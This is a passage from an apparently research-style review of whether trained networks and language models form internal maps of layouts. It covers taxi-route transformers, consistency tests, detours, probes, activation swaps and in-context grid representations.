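Random names are a sensible precaution anyway. The names A to I follow the rows of the nine-room building, so a model could guess that E is in the middle without reading about the corridors. Herbst and colleagues found a similar leak when they renumbered the places in graph problems. In one type of problem, the right answer had always split the places into a low-numbered block and a high-numbered block. Models trained on these problems lost accuracy when random numbering removed the pattern. *GRAIN* (2026) tries to make models less sensitive to such changes by rewarding them during training for consistency across different names and stories.

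A third approach is to limit how far back the model can look. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models explore 72 real indoor scenes through photographs, then answer several questions about each exploration, 994 in all. Some questions were logically linked so that their answers could be checked against each other. The models kept the first picture, the eight most recent ones and a text record of their movements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 74.0%, and its score rose to 85.6% when it could see every picture along an ideal route.

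To judge how well the models explored, Liu and colleagues also had them answer from pictures taken on a random walk. When the models got only the most recent pictures from the walk, the strongest models scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher by exploring for themselves. Most of this lead disappeared when they got all the pictures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lose much of what they saw once it is out of view. The models knew all the questions before they started exploring, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered anything they weren't looking for.

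## Do models trained on routes learn the street plan behind them?

In most of the tests so far, the prompt contained the layout, so a model could reread it. Researchers can rule this out by training a network on routes through one fixed place and then giving it only a start and a goal. Any information the network has about the streets must then be in its weights.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They matched the pick-up and drop-off points of real rides to a street plan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each with a direction of travel. They wrote each route as a start, a goal, a list of compass moves such as "north" or "southwest", and an end marker. The text doesn't name the intersections along the way. They then trained transformers from scratch to predict the next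 move, using three kinds of route:

- Shortest paths follow the shortest route between the two ends of a real ride.
- Noisy shortest paths do the same after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic.
- Random walks start at a random intersection and take random turns, and the "goal" is wherever the walk stops.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Tokens | Passes through the data | Parameters |
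|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | Until results on unseen routes got worse | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 5 | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1 | 1.5 billion |

All three networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and goal. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were also the shortest possible. Because the pairs were new, the networks could not have simply looked up a memorized route for each pair, but they could have used memorized pieces of routes. Every part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so many of the test routes had probably appeared inside longer training routes.

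The networks also passed two common checks. Their top predicted next move was almost always legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases.

### Same room, same continuations

A legal next move is weak evidence that a model has a map. In the nine-room building, a system that always went back the way it came would make only legal moves after its first one, even with no record of the layout.

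Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations, using a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. For the nine rooms, the theorem means that if two walks end in the same room, the same continuations are possible after both. If they end in different rooms, some continuation is possible after only one of them.

Starting from A, the walk "south" ends in D. So does "east, west, south", which goes to B and back to A first. The compression test checks whether a system allows exactly the same continuations after both walks, as it must if it has the layout.

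The distinction test checks whether a system separates rooms that are different. One step isn't always enough to tell two rooms apart. Rooms E and H, the only two of the nine with the same exits, both allow only "west", but "west, south" leads from E through D to G, while from H it leads to G and then into a wall. Many intersections in Manhattan share the same exits. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, sorted 4,516 intersections by their legal moves and got only 104 groups.

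Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. They report three scores, each from 0 to 1:

- For compression precision, they take two walks to the same intersection with the same goal and generate 30 continuations after one of them. The pair passes only if the network allows all 30 after the other walk too. The score is the share of pairs that pass.
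- For distinction recall, they take continuations that are possible from one intersection but not from another. The score is the share that the network also allows from only the correct one.
- For distinction precision, they take continuations that the network allows from one intersection but not from another. The score is the share that the real streets separate in the same way.

The system that always turns back fails the compression test because it allows only "north" after reaching D from A and only "south" after reaching D from G.

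| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguishes different intersections almost perfectly, but in half of the cases it treats two walks to the same intersection differently. It passed this compression test every time when the test looked only one move ahead.

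Vafa and colleagues also tried the tests on general-purpose language models, using puzzles about how to seat three people. The models could reason in text before answering. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible (its compression precision was 0.21). The models are old, and the puzzles don't involve routes.

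### How strict are the scores?

The distinction scores penalize networks trained on shortest paths, even if they know every corridor. Suppose a system has a perfect list of the nine-room building's corridors and always takes the shortest route to I. From E it goes west, north and east, and from H it goes west, north and north. It rejects "west, south" from E because that leads away from I, so it loses recall on a continuation that distinguishes E from H. It also loses precision because it allows "west, north, east" from E but not from H, although both rooms permit it.

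The compression test doesn't penalise such a system, because the system takes the same route from D however it reached D. The low compression scores are therefore more informative. But the test reaches each intersection by random walks, and the networks trained on shortest paths had no wandering routes in their training data.

The 1% threshold also matters. These results come from a smaller set of tests, so the figures for 1% differ slightly from the main ones:

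| Threshold | Shortest paths, compression | Noisy shortest paths, compression | Random walks, compression | Random walks, distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, almost every move counts as allowed. Walks to the same place then have matching sets of allowed moves, but so do walks to different places, and distinction recall collapses. Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the networks has a coherent street plan at any threshold. That seems right for the networks trained on shortest paths, but it is less clear for the random-walk network, which at a threshold of 0.01% scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall.

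A compression score of 0.50 may also be less bad than it sounds, because one rejected move in any of the 30 continuations fails the whole pair. If each continuation has 70 moves, a pair passes only if the network accepts all 2,100. A network that independently rejected one move in 3,000 would pass only about half the time. Some rejections may be trivial, since a move with a probability of 1.1% after one walk and 0.9% after the other is enough to fail the pair.

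### Forced detours

Detours test the same ability in a more practical way. As a network gave directions, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, chosen either at random or because the network rated them least likely. They made sure the taxi could still reach the goal within the 100-move limit. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes and type of detour | No detours | 1% chance at each move | 10% | 50% | 75% |
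|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, least likely | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, least likely | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks, least likely | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

In the 1% column, each move had a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 moves, so roughly 68% of routes should have had no detour. Almost exactly that share stayed valid, which means that a single forced detour nearly always ruined the route for the network trained on shortest paths.

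A system that recites stored directions would fail in this way. Suppose it has memorised "east, east, south, south" for the route from A to I in the nine-room building, and someone forces it south on the first move. If it follows the rest of its list, it goes east into E and then walks into a wall.

But a system with a good map can also fail if it loses track of its position after an unusual turn. The test is easier for the network trained on random walks than for the other two, because random detours resemble the random turns in its training data.

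### Drawing the street plan from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street plan behind each network's routes. They collected routes for 6,400 random pairs of start and goal, which were harder than the earlier test pairs, and only 65% to 80% of the routes were valid. A program then traced each route across the real intersections, drawing real streets wherever it could. When a route made an impossible turn, the program added a false street, ending it where the rest of the route could continue longest before another impossible turn. The program limited each intersection to four exits and each street to half a mile.

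In the plan for the random-walk network, some streets labeled "northwest" run east, and others would need flyovers. Even with these false streets, the program couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. When it allowed eight exits per intersection and streets up to a mile long, 1,323 still didn't fit.

To test whether random errors alone could explain why the plan drawn from the network's routes differed from the real one, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The plan drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real street plan. So the network's mistakes aren't just isolated wrong directions.

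The false streets in a reconstruction could still come from a network that has the right street plan but loses track of the taxi's position. If one direction in an otherwise correct route is wrong, the later moves still follow the true streets, so the program can often repair the route with one short false street. If the network continues as if the taxi were somewhere else, the later moves belong to that other place, and the program may have to invent several streets to fit them. An incoherent reconstruction therefore shows that the network's routes don't fit one sensible street plan, but not whether the fault lies in the stored plan or in the tracking of the taxi.

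### Losing track of position on a correct map

Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the random-walk network to locate the fault. They could correctly identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the network's internal record of the position and checked whether it chose the correct move from the new intersection. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they tested.

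The network also represents where streets lead. The researchers trained probes to predict from its activations which intersection a legal move would reach, with 89.2% accuracy on intersections held out of training. They also found a signal for the direction of the goal. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves over 99% of the time, but its success rate for goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

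By this report's definition, the random-walk network has a map-like representation, but it has little ability to plan. It represents the exits and the direction of the goal, and always taking the exit that seems closest to the goal can lead to a dead end.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's illegal moves to overlap between its records of different intersections. The network packs thousands of these records into a small part of its activations. When the signal for the true position is weak, the record of another intersection can become stronger than it, and the network then picks a move that is legal at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from the goal. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the states in their version of the reconstruction test, but account for 57% of the routes that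 go wrong with an illegal move.

Their explanation also applies to the compression test. In all 146 pairs of walks they checked, the activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both walks, but 94 of the pairs still failed the test. The errors occurred in the long continuations. When they kept the walks the same and moved the goal from at most 4 moves away to at least 61, compression precision fell from 0.98 to 0.17. This suggests that the test measures how reliably a network follows a long route as well as whether it recognises the same place twice.

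As a final check, they strengthened the signal for the true position after every move:

| Test of the random-walk network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with frequent detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression precision | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The improvement supports the researchers' account, but many failures remain even though they supplied the correct position. Either the added signal was too weak or something else also goes wrong.

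Beckmann and colleagues' results don't show that the networks trained on shortest paths learned the street plan. With the same method, they could reliably identify the position at only 12.7% of intersections for networks trained on shortest paths and 17.1% for those trained on noisy shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues' probe scored much higher, at 91% and 92%, partly because the two measures differ. The probe's score is the share of all positions along the test routes that it identifies correctly, so busy intersections count for more, while Beckmann and colleagues count every intersection once.

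Other researchers have retrained networks on the taxi data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a narrower network with 48 layers and trains it to predict its next internal state as well as the next move. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this network succeeded on 78.5% of detours and had a compression precision of 0.56. The same narrow network with ordinary training did almost as well (77.5% and 0.52), so much of the gain on detours came from the change in the network's shape. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and detour results from training networks to predict several moves at once.

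### Do networks use the layout to learn something new?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use what they call an inductive-bias probe to test whether a network relies on a layout. They train the network a little further on a new task. If it relies on the layout, it should use the layout to generalise from a few examples.

One version uses a line of up to five positions. The researchers trained networks on random walks made up of "left", "right" and "stay" moves. They then randomly labeled each position 0 or 1 and trained the networks on a small set of walks, each paired with the label of its final position. A network that relies on position should give the same label to any two walks that end in the same place.

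With five positions, the networks' preferred moves were always legal, but the transformer did poorly on the new task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 for treating walks with the same end point alike and 0.68 for telling different end points apart. A transformer not trained on the walks scored 0.27 and 0.74. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after training on the walks.

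Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks tend to group places by their legal next moves. They trained a network to report the board in the game Othello, and when it got some squares wrong, the board it reported often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. In the nine-room building, such a network would treat E and H alike.

Beckmann and colleagues report that the random-walk taxi network has this tendency too. It gives similar internal records to intersections with the same legal moves but still distinguishes individual intersections, so a bias towards grouping places by their exits is compatible with a detailed map. The similarity even helps, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same exits still makes a legal move.

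A poor result on an inductive-bias probe shows that a network's map, if it has one, isn't readily available for new uses. It doesn't prove that the network has no map, since a little extra training might build on some other feature of its activations. In an example from physics in the same paper, a transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it to predict the forces on them, its answers followed a different wrong law in each of five samples of solar systems.

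### Separate links that form a whole

There is also evidence that networks can learn more of a layout than their training requires. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* returns to the star graph, where similar networks did no better than guessing when the prompt listed the links. This time, the researchers trained a network on one huge star until it had memorised every link in its weights. Each link was a separate example, with one place as the question and a neighbour as the answer. For some branches, other examples gave the end and asked for the full route from the centre. The network could then also give the full routes to the ends of the other branches, although its training had never included those complete routes.

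The first move is again the hard part. A network with only a lookup table of links would have to trace the branch back from the goal one link at a time, and its training examples didn't include this backward tracing. The researchers found that the network had arranged its vectors for the places so that their similarity reflects how many links apart the places are, even for places that never appeared together in training. The network can then choose the first move in one step by comparing the centre's neighbours with the goal. The same kind of global arrangement also formed when the researchers trained networks on the links alone, without any routes.

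The arrangement is map-like, but it isn't a coordinate map of a building. For the nine-room building, it would look more like the drawing with the rooms in a single row, where H and I are at opposite ends even though they are neighbours.

For the large stars, the researchers had to include every link in both directions, and they added filler tokens to make training more stable. A star also has only one direct route between any two places, so the task hardly tests whether a network recognises a place reached in a new way. The star network's training data named every place and all its neighbours, while the taxi networks were given only a start, a goal and a string of compass moves, and had to infer which intersection each move led to. The two results are compatible because a network may form a global layout easily from named links but with much more difficulty from routes.

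### Better routes, worse map

The kind of route in the training data seems to matter more than the amount. The noisy-path and random-walk networks are the same size. Over its five passes, the noisy-path network processed about 8.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network, and it still scored far worse on every test of the street plan. (The random walks did contain nearly three times as many different tokens.)

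Random walks probably help because every legal exit from an intersection is about equally likely, so the network has to learn exactly which exits exist to predict the next step. On a shortest path, usually only one exit is right for a given goal, and the network can predict almost as well without learning the others. Random walks also reach the same intersection by many routes, which makes it inefficient to learn each approach separately.

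Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello between a network trained on synthetic games and one trained on championship games. The synthetic-game network had a compression precision of 0.98, and the championship network had 0.00. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with other legal ones, the championship network's share of valid games fell from 100% to about 70%, while the synthetic-game network's share hardly fell.

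The taxi network trained on random walks has the best map but produces the worst routes. For pairs 10 to 25 moves apart, Beckmann and colleagues found that its routes were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary, because they wander like the walks it learned from. Anyone who judged the networks by their routes would pick the one trained on shortest paths. That network gets no layout in its prompt and writes only the moves, yet it fails most compression tests, and one forced turn usually ruins its route. So ruling out written search doesn't establish that a network has a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that this network does represent the direction of the goal, and it may rely on that and on stretches of route learned in training.

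## What can be learned from the model's internal states?

A model's answers may not show whether it has an internal map, however many routes an experimenter asks for, because a model that rereads the prompt each time can answer as if it had one. Researchers who have the model's weights can learn more by recording its activations while it reads about a building and changing them before it answers. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights private, so nearly all of this evidence comes from smaller open-weight models and from networks that researchers trained themselves.

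### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest probe is linear. It estimates a property, such as the column a room is in, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test them on others. For positions, they often report R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

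Even a high probe score shows only that a probe can decode positions, not that the network uses them. In the Manhattan study, the network trained on shortest paths had a high probe score but handled detours badly. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation *deployable* in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and *inert* if it doesn't, even if a probe can decode it.

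Researchers can test whether the network uses part of its state by ablation, which means removing that part, usually by setting it to zero. If accuracy falls, the part probably mattered, though zeros can also disrupt a network simply because they didn't occur there in training. Removing a random part of the same size is a sensible control. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

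A more informative method is to swap activations, replacing some of the states from one prompt with states from another. The network itself produces the new states, and the researcher can predict a specific wrong answer. If the model gives exactly that answer, this is much better evidence than if its performance merely gets worse.

### Three people and two relationships

Qin and colleagues used swaps to find out whether language models store links or positions. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, then asked about a third that followed from them. The 14 settings included family trees, orderings such as age and height, networks of genes that activate or repress each other, and equalities between variables. The models answered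 in one word, without a chain of thought. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relationship, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

The question came after the two statements, so any structure in the activations over those statements formed before the model processed the question.

An early experiment tested for such a structure. The researchers gave the model "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol" and, separately, the same sentences about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then replaced the states at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". The model now named Alice as Eve's mother. If it had stored "has mother Daisy" as a fact about Eve, it should have named Daisy. It also named Carol as Eve's daughter, although the researchers hadn't changed the sentence about Carol. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family,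 which suggests that the model represents a structure of roles and attaches names to them. Further swaps showed that it wasn't just tracking word order.

The main experiment asks what the structure consists of. It uses two contexts that differ only in the first relationship:

```
Context 1:  Alice has daughter Beth.  Beth has daughter Carol.
Context 2:  Alice has mother Beth.    Beth has daughter Carol.
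```

Everyone is female. In context 1, Alice is Carol's grandmother. In context 2, Beth is the mother of both Alice and Carol, so they are sisters. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model reads each context, and the researchers record its activations at every word and every layer.
2. They take the activations from context 1 and replace those over the last words, "has daughter Carol", with the activations over the same words in context 2.
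3. They ask a question, such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice, while holding the activations over the two statements at these combined values.
4. They compare the probabilities of the possible answers with those from an unaltered context 1. They repeat all this 50 times with new names.

The replaced words are identical in both contexts, so the new activations can differ from the old ones only because of what the model read before them. If the model stores links, the new activations should contain just "Beth has daughter Carol". Combined with the first link from context 1, this still makes Alice Carol's grandmother. If the model instead gives each person a position as it reads, the new activations should place Carol level with Alice, as in context 2, which would make them sisters.

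The swap includes the words "has daughter" as well as the final name because a model that tracks positions could compute the next person's position before it reaches her name.

Across the models and settings, the answers matched context 1 in most cases, so Qin and colleagues conclude that the models mainly store links and combine them after the question arrives. In this report's terms, this structure is a link graph.

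The exceptions came mostly from family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two contexts, so that Carol's states came from the context with two daughters, some of Gemma 3 27B's answers fitted stored positions, but its answer to another question about the same altered family fitted stored links. Some of Llama 3.1 70B's answers also fitted stored positions, with the contexts in their original roles.

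One explanation is that the states over "has daughter Carol" carry a spare copy of the first link, which the model sometimes uses. But a spare copy wouldn't readily explain why the swap also disturbed answers about Beth and Carol, whose relationship is the same in both contexts. Stored positions would explain it, because Carol's transplanted position is two generations below Alice and Beth's position in the receiving context is one generation above Alice, which makes Beth Carol's great-grandmother. Qin and colleagues suspect that the models hold both kinds of information, but they don't know what determines which kind a model uses for a given question.

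### A fault that looks like a missing map

Another result from the same study complicates the consistency tests described earlier. Attention retrieves information through pairs of vectors called keys and values. The key determines which later tokens retrieve the information, and the value contains the information itself. In Gemma 3 27B, Qin and colleagues could remove the names from about 99% of the keys and values with little effect on the model's answers. Some of the remaining pairs led from a name to a family role, and others from a role to a name.

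The researchers then replaced the values that led back to the name "Alice" with the corresponding ones for "Daisy". The model still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but it answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother. These answers contradict each other, even though the researchers hadn't changed any of the links.

A model's answers about a building could conflict for the same reason. If it gives six moves from E to I and a different number from I to E, its record of the corridors may be correct, and the error may be in how it matches names to rooms.

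The key and value vectors also show the weakness of ablation. At some stages of the removal, the model could answer from either the vectors that still had names or the ones the researchers had stripped. A set of vectors can therefore be enough for the task without being necessary.

### How far does the family result extend to routes?

Qin and colleagues tested relationships of at most two steps. With three people in a line there are no junctions, loops or dead ends, so the model never has to choose which link to follow, as it would in a search. The results also don't show what a model does when it can write out its reasoning.

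Only three of the 14 settings are spatial (east and west, north and south, ahead and behind), and each has a single dimension. The swap is also harder to interpret in these settings. If the library is east of the museum and the museum is east of the station, the library must be east of the station. If the library is west of the museum instead, it could be east or west of the station, so the right answer is "Unknown". One of the two contexts therefore always lacks a definite answer, and the models don't reliably say "Unknown" when they should.

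A short walk through the nine-room building would avoid this problem. Suppose all the rooms are the same size and the model reads one of these descriptions:

```
Context 1:  A leads east to B.   B leads east to C.  C leads south to F.
Context 2:  A leads north to B.  B leads east to C.  C leads south to F.
```

F is southeast of A in context 1 and directly east of A in context 2. The experimenter replaces the model's states from the second "leads" onwards with those from context 2, then asks for the direction of F from A. The model should answer "southeast" if it stores links and "east" if it stores positions. The test uses three steps and two dimensions, and the experimenter could lengthen it one room at a time to see whether models switch from one method to the other.

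### Positions in a network trained on random walks

A network can learn to store positions if its training favours doing so. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters, on walks through 4 by 4 grids. Each grid had new random names for its 16 places, so the networks had to learn every layout from the prompt. A walk looked like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

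- The random-walk model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps.
- The first shortest-path model read a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once, then had to give a shortest path between two of them.
- The second shortest-path model started as a copy of the first. The researchers trained it further on the same task with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in the prompt.

A probe predicted each place's column and row from the random-walk model's internal states, with R² rising from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. The probe's directions for columns and rows were almost at right angles, as they would be on a coordinate map.

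To find the layer by which the model no longer needed the direction words, they set its states at all but the last of those words to zero, starting at a different layer each time. They left the place names intact. The model then had to complete a loop, such as north, west, south and east, by naming the place where it had started. For loops of four to twelve moves, accuracy was near zero when they removed the directions at an early layer, but jumped to 100% when they removed them at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, then, the model had moved the information it needed from those words to other parts of its state.

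In the shortest-path models, accuracy rose gradually, without such a jump, as the researchers removed the directions at progressively later layers. Both models relied on these directions in all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep retracing the path instead of using a finished map.

The random-walk model also did best on layouts larger than those in training, although the tests differed:

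| Model | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Next step on a 5 by 5 grid | 98.3% |
| First shortest-path model | Paths across a 5 by 5 grid from edge to edge | 3.6% |
| Second shortest-path model | Paths across a 5 by 5 grid from edge to edge | 78% |
| Second shortest-path model | All paths on a 5 by 5 grid | 42.2% |
| Second shortest-path model | All paths on a 6 by 6 grid | 17.38% |

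A legal next step is much easier to produce than a complete shortest path, so the first row isn't comparable with the others. With two or three steps of context, the model was right every time and strongly favoured turning back, which is always legal. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps as this preference weakened, then rose above 96% after 30 steps. The later rise is better evidence of a layout than the perfect score at the start.

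The experiment also doesn't show that random walks alone produced the positions. The models differed in their task as well as their data, and the shortest-path models weren't trained to predict the walk in the prompt. The second shortest-path model had random walks in its prompts and still relied on the direction words, so including them wasn't enough. The positions may come from learning to predict every step of the walk, but the experiment didn't test that separately. The researchers also removed directions and measured the effect on loops for one model and on shortest paths for the other two, so part of the contrast may come from the difference in tests.

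The probe shows that positions are readable at layer 8, and the ablation shows that the model no longer needs the direction words there. Neither result shows that the model uses those positions. Testing that would require changing a place's stored column and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. At layer 1, Baumgartner and colleagues moved a direction signal from one prompt into another and redirected the next step in 97.4% of trials, but that signal is a single instruction to move, such as "east", and not a layout.

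Even so, the random-walk model probably works differently from the models Qin and colleagues tested. It seems to combine moves into positions as it reads, while the language models mostly leave the links separate until they get a question. The two findings are compatible because the random-walk model was trained only on grids and the language models on ordinary text. Every grid also had all its doors open, so a place's position determined its exits and the model didn't need a separate record of the links.

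### Switching corridors on and off

Researchers have changed individual links in networks trained on mazes with walls. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy et al., 2023) studied small transformers trained to solve mazes described in the prompt as lists of connections. Linear probes could reconstruct the entire maze from the activations at a single token. The paper also identified attention heads that seemed to help pick out valid next cells. These results rest mainly on decoding, so they don't establish whether the networks used the whole reconstructed maze.

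In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active only occasionally. They found features for individual connections in the maze, and changing these features changed the networks' routes. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. This would make sense if the network holds a connection in more than one place, because suppressing one copy would leave the others, while adding a single copy may be enough to create a new corridor.

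The networks could also handle more connections than their training mazes had when the researchers added the extra connections inside the network, but they failed when the prompt listed the same connections. A network can therefore score low on unfamiliar mazes because it misreads the maze, even if the rest of the network could have found the route. Claude models showed a similar weakness on MazeBench, where they misread pictures but did well with text grids.

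These networks come closest to meeting the definition of a map-like representation with links. Representing links doesn't determine how a network uses them. The small networks that trace routes backwards or merge sets of reachable places show some possible uses.

### A grid that forms while the model reads

General-purpose language models have had no such training, but their activations can still reflect a layout. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" in a 4 by 4 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence of words visited on a long random walk through it. The prompt contained only these words, with no directions or mention of a grid. For each word, they averaged the activations over its recent appearances, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components). After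 about 1,400 words, the plot showed a recognisable grid.

Park and colleagues measured how well the activations fit the layout by adding up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. This sum, the Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting legal next words, which they took as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it. When they arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the familiar weekly circle appeared in the first two components and the new ring in the third and fourth.

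The paper considers whether the model was just copying earlier moves from the walk. It compares the model's accuracy curve with that of a copier that is always right after seeing a word once or twice, and the curves don't match. But this rules out only a very good copier. A model that copies less reliably, and improves as it sees each move more often, could follow a different curve.

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model does copy. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use these records to find what followed the current word last time. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word earlier must be one of its neighbours, so copying it always gives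 a legal move.

Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behave in each of these ways and switched off the top 32 of each kind:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on next words | Grid shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. The second row matters most because the grid remained while the predictions got much worse, so the grid's shape was not enough for the model to make good predictions.

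Arditi also showed how the shape could arise as a by-product of previous-token heads, which add some information about the preceding word to each word's vector. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so over many appearances a word's average vector comes to contain some information about each neighbour. Arditi gave 16 places random vectors, added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors, and got a clear grid in a single step. The explanation is incomplete because previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, but the grid appears only much later.

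The same calculation shows that this layout would reflect corridors, not positions, because the vectors mix only along corridors. In the nine-room building, A's vector would gain a half share each of B and D, and E's would gain D, so A and E would both contain some of D's vector. H's vector would gain G, and I's would gain F, so H and I would have no vector in common, although only a wall separates them. In Park and colleagues' open grid, adjacent places are always linked, so a link graph and a coordinate map produce the same picture. In a grid with some walls, they would produce different pictures.

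### Do models use the shape?

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think that Llama 3.1 8B both copies moves and infers the layout. They paired prompts containing walks on a grid with prompts containing walks on a ring, so that both prompts in a pair ended with the same word. They then put the activations at that word from one prompt into the other. In late layers, this made the model predict neighbours from the first prompt's layout, including some reached by links that never occurred in the receiving prompt.

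This result doesn't exclude copying. The links could have appeared in the prompt that supplied the activations, and in a late layer the state at the last word may already contain the words the model was about to predict. Moving the state would then just move the finished prediction.

A second intervention is less open to this objection. The researchers averaged the difference between grid states and ring states over many prompts and added it to the activations in new ring prompts. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Predictions for links that hadn't occurred in the prompt were much harder to shift, which again suggests that the model relies heavily on copying. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also argues against copying as the only mechanism,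 because a model that had read walks on a 6 by 6 grid did well on short test walks it hadn't seen. Ransome also reproduced the grid shape in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and tried to reconcile the two sides.

All of these tests involve predicting the next word of a walk, which a model can do by copying. Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the layout for anything else. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, after first confirming that the layout formed in the models' internal states.

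One experiment changed only where the walk appeared. When the walk began the models' own reply, they reliably continued it with a legal word. When it was in the user's message and the models had to reply with the next word, they often failed, although their activations fitted the layout equally well. A few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer were enough to cause the difference. Such a gap could disrupt simple copying, because the last word of the walk no longer comes directly before the prediction.

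In another experiment, the prompt gave a walk and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing a word with the word two rows below it. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was low overall and reached about 40% in the best cases on 4 by 4 grids. For rules that move one step, picking a neighbour at random would get about a third right there. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models got more than 75% right, so they could learn the rule. The activations also lost some of the grid shape when the words appeared in the examples. The shape seems to have had little effect on the models' answers in this task.

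Written reasoning helped only partly. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, did better than the open-weight models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Nobody outside the companies can see these models' activations, so it isn't clear whether a grid ever formed in them.

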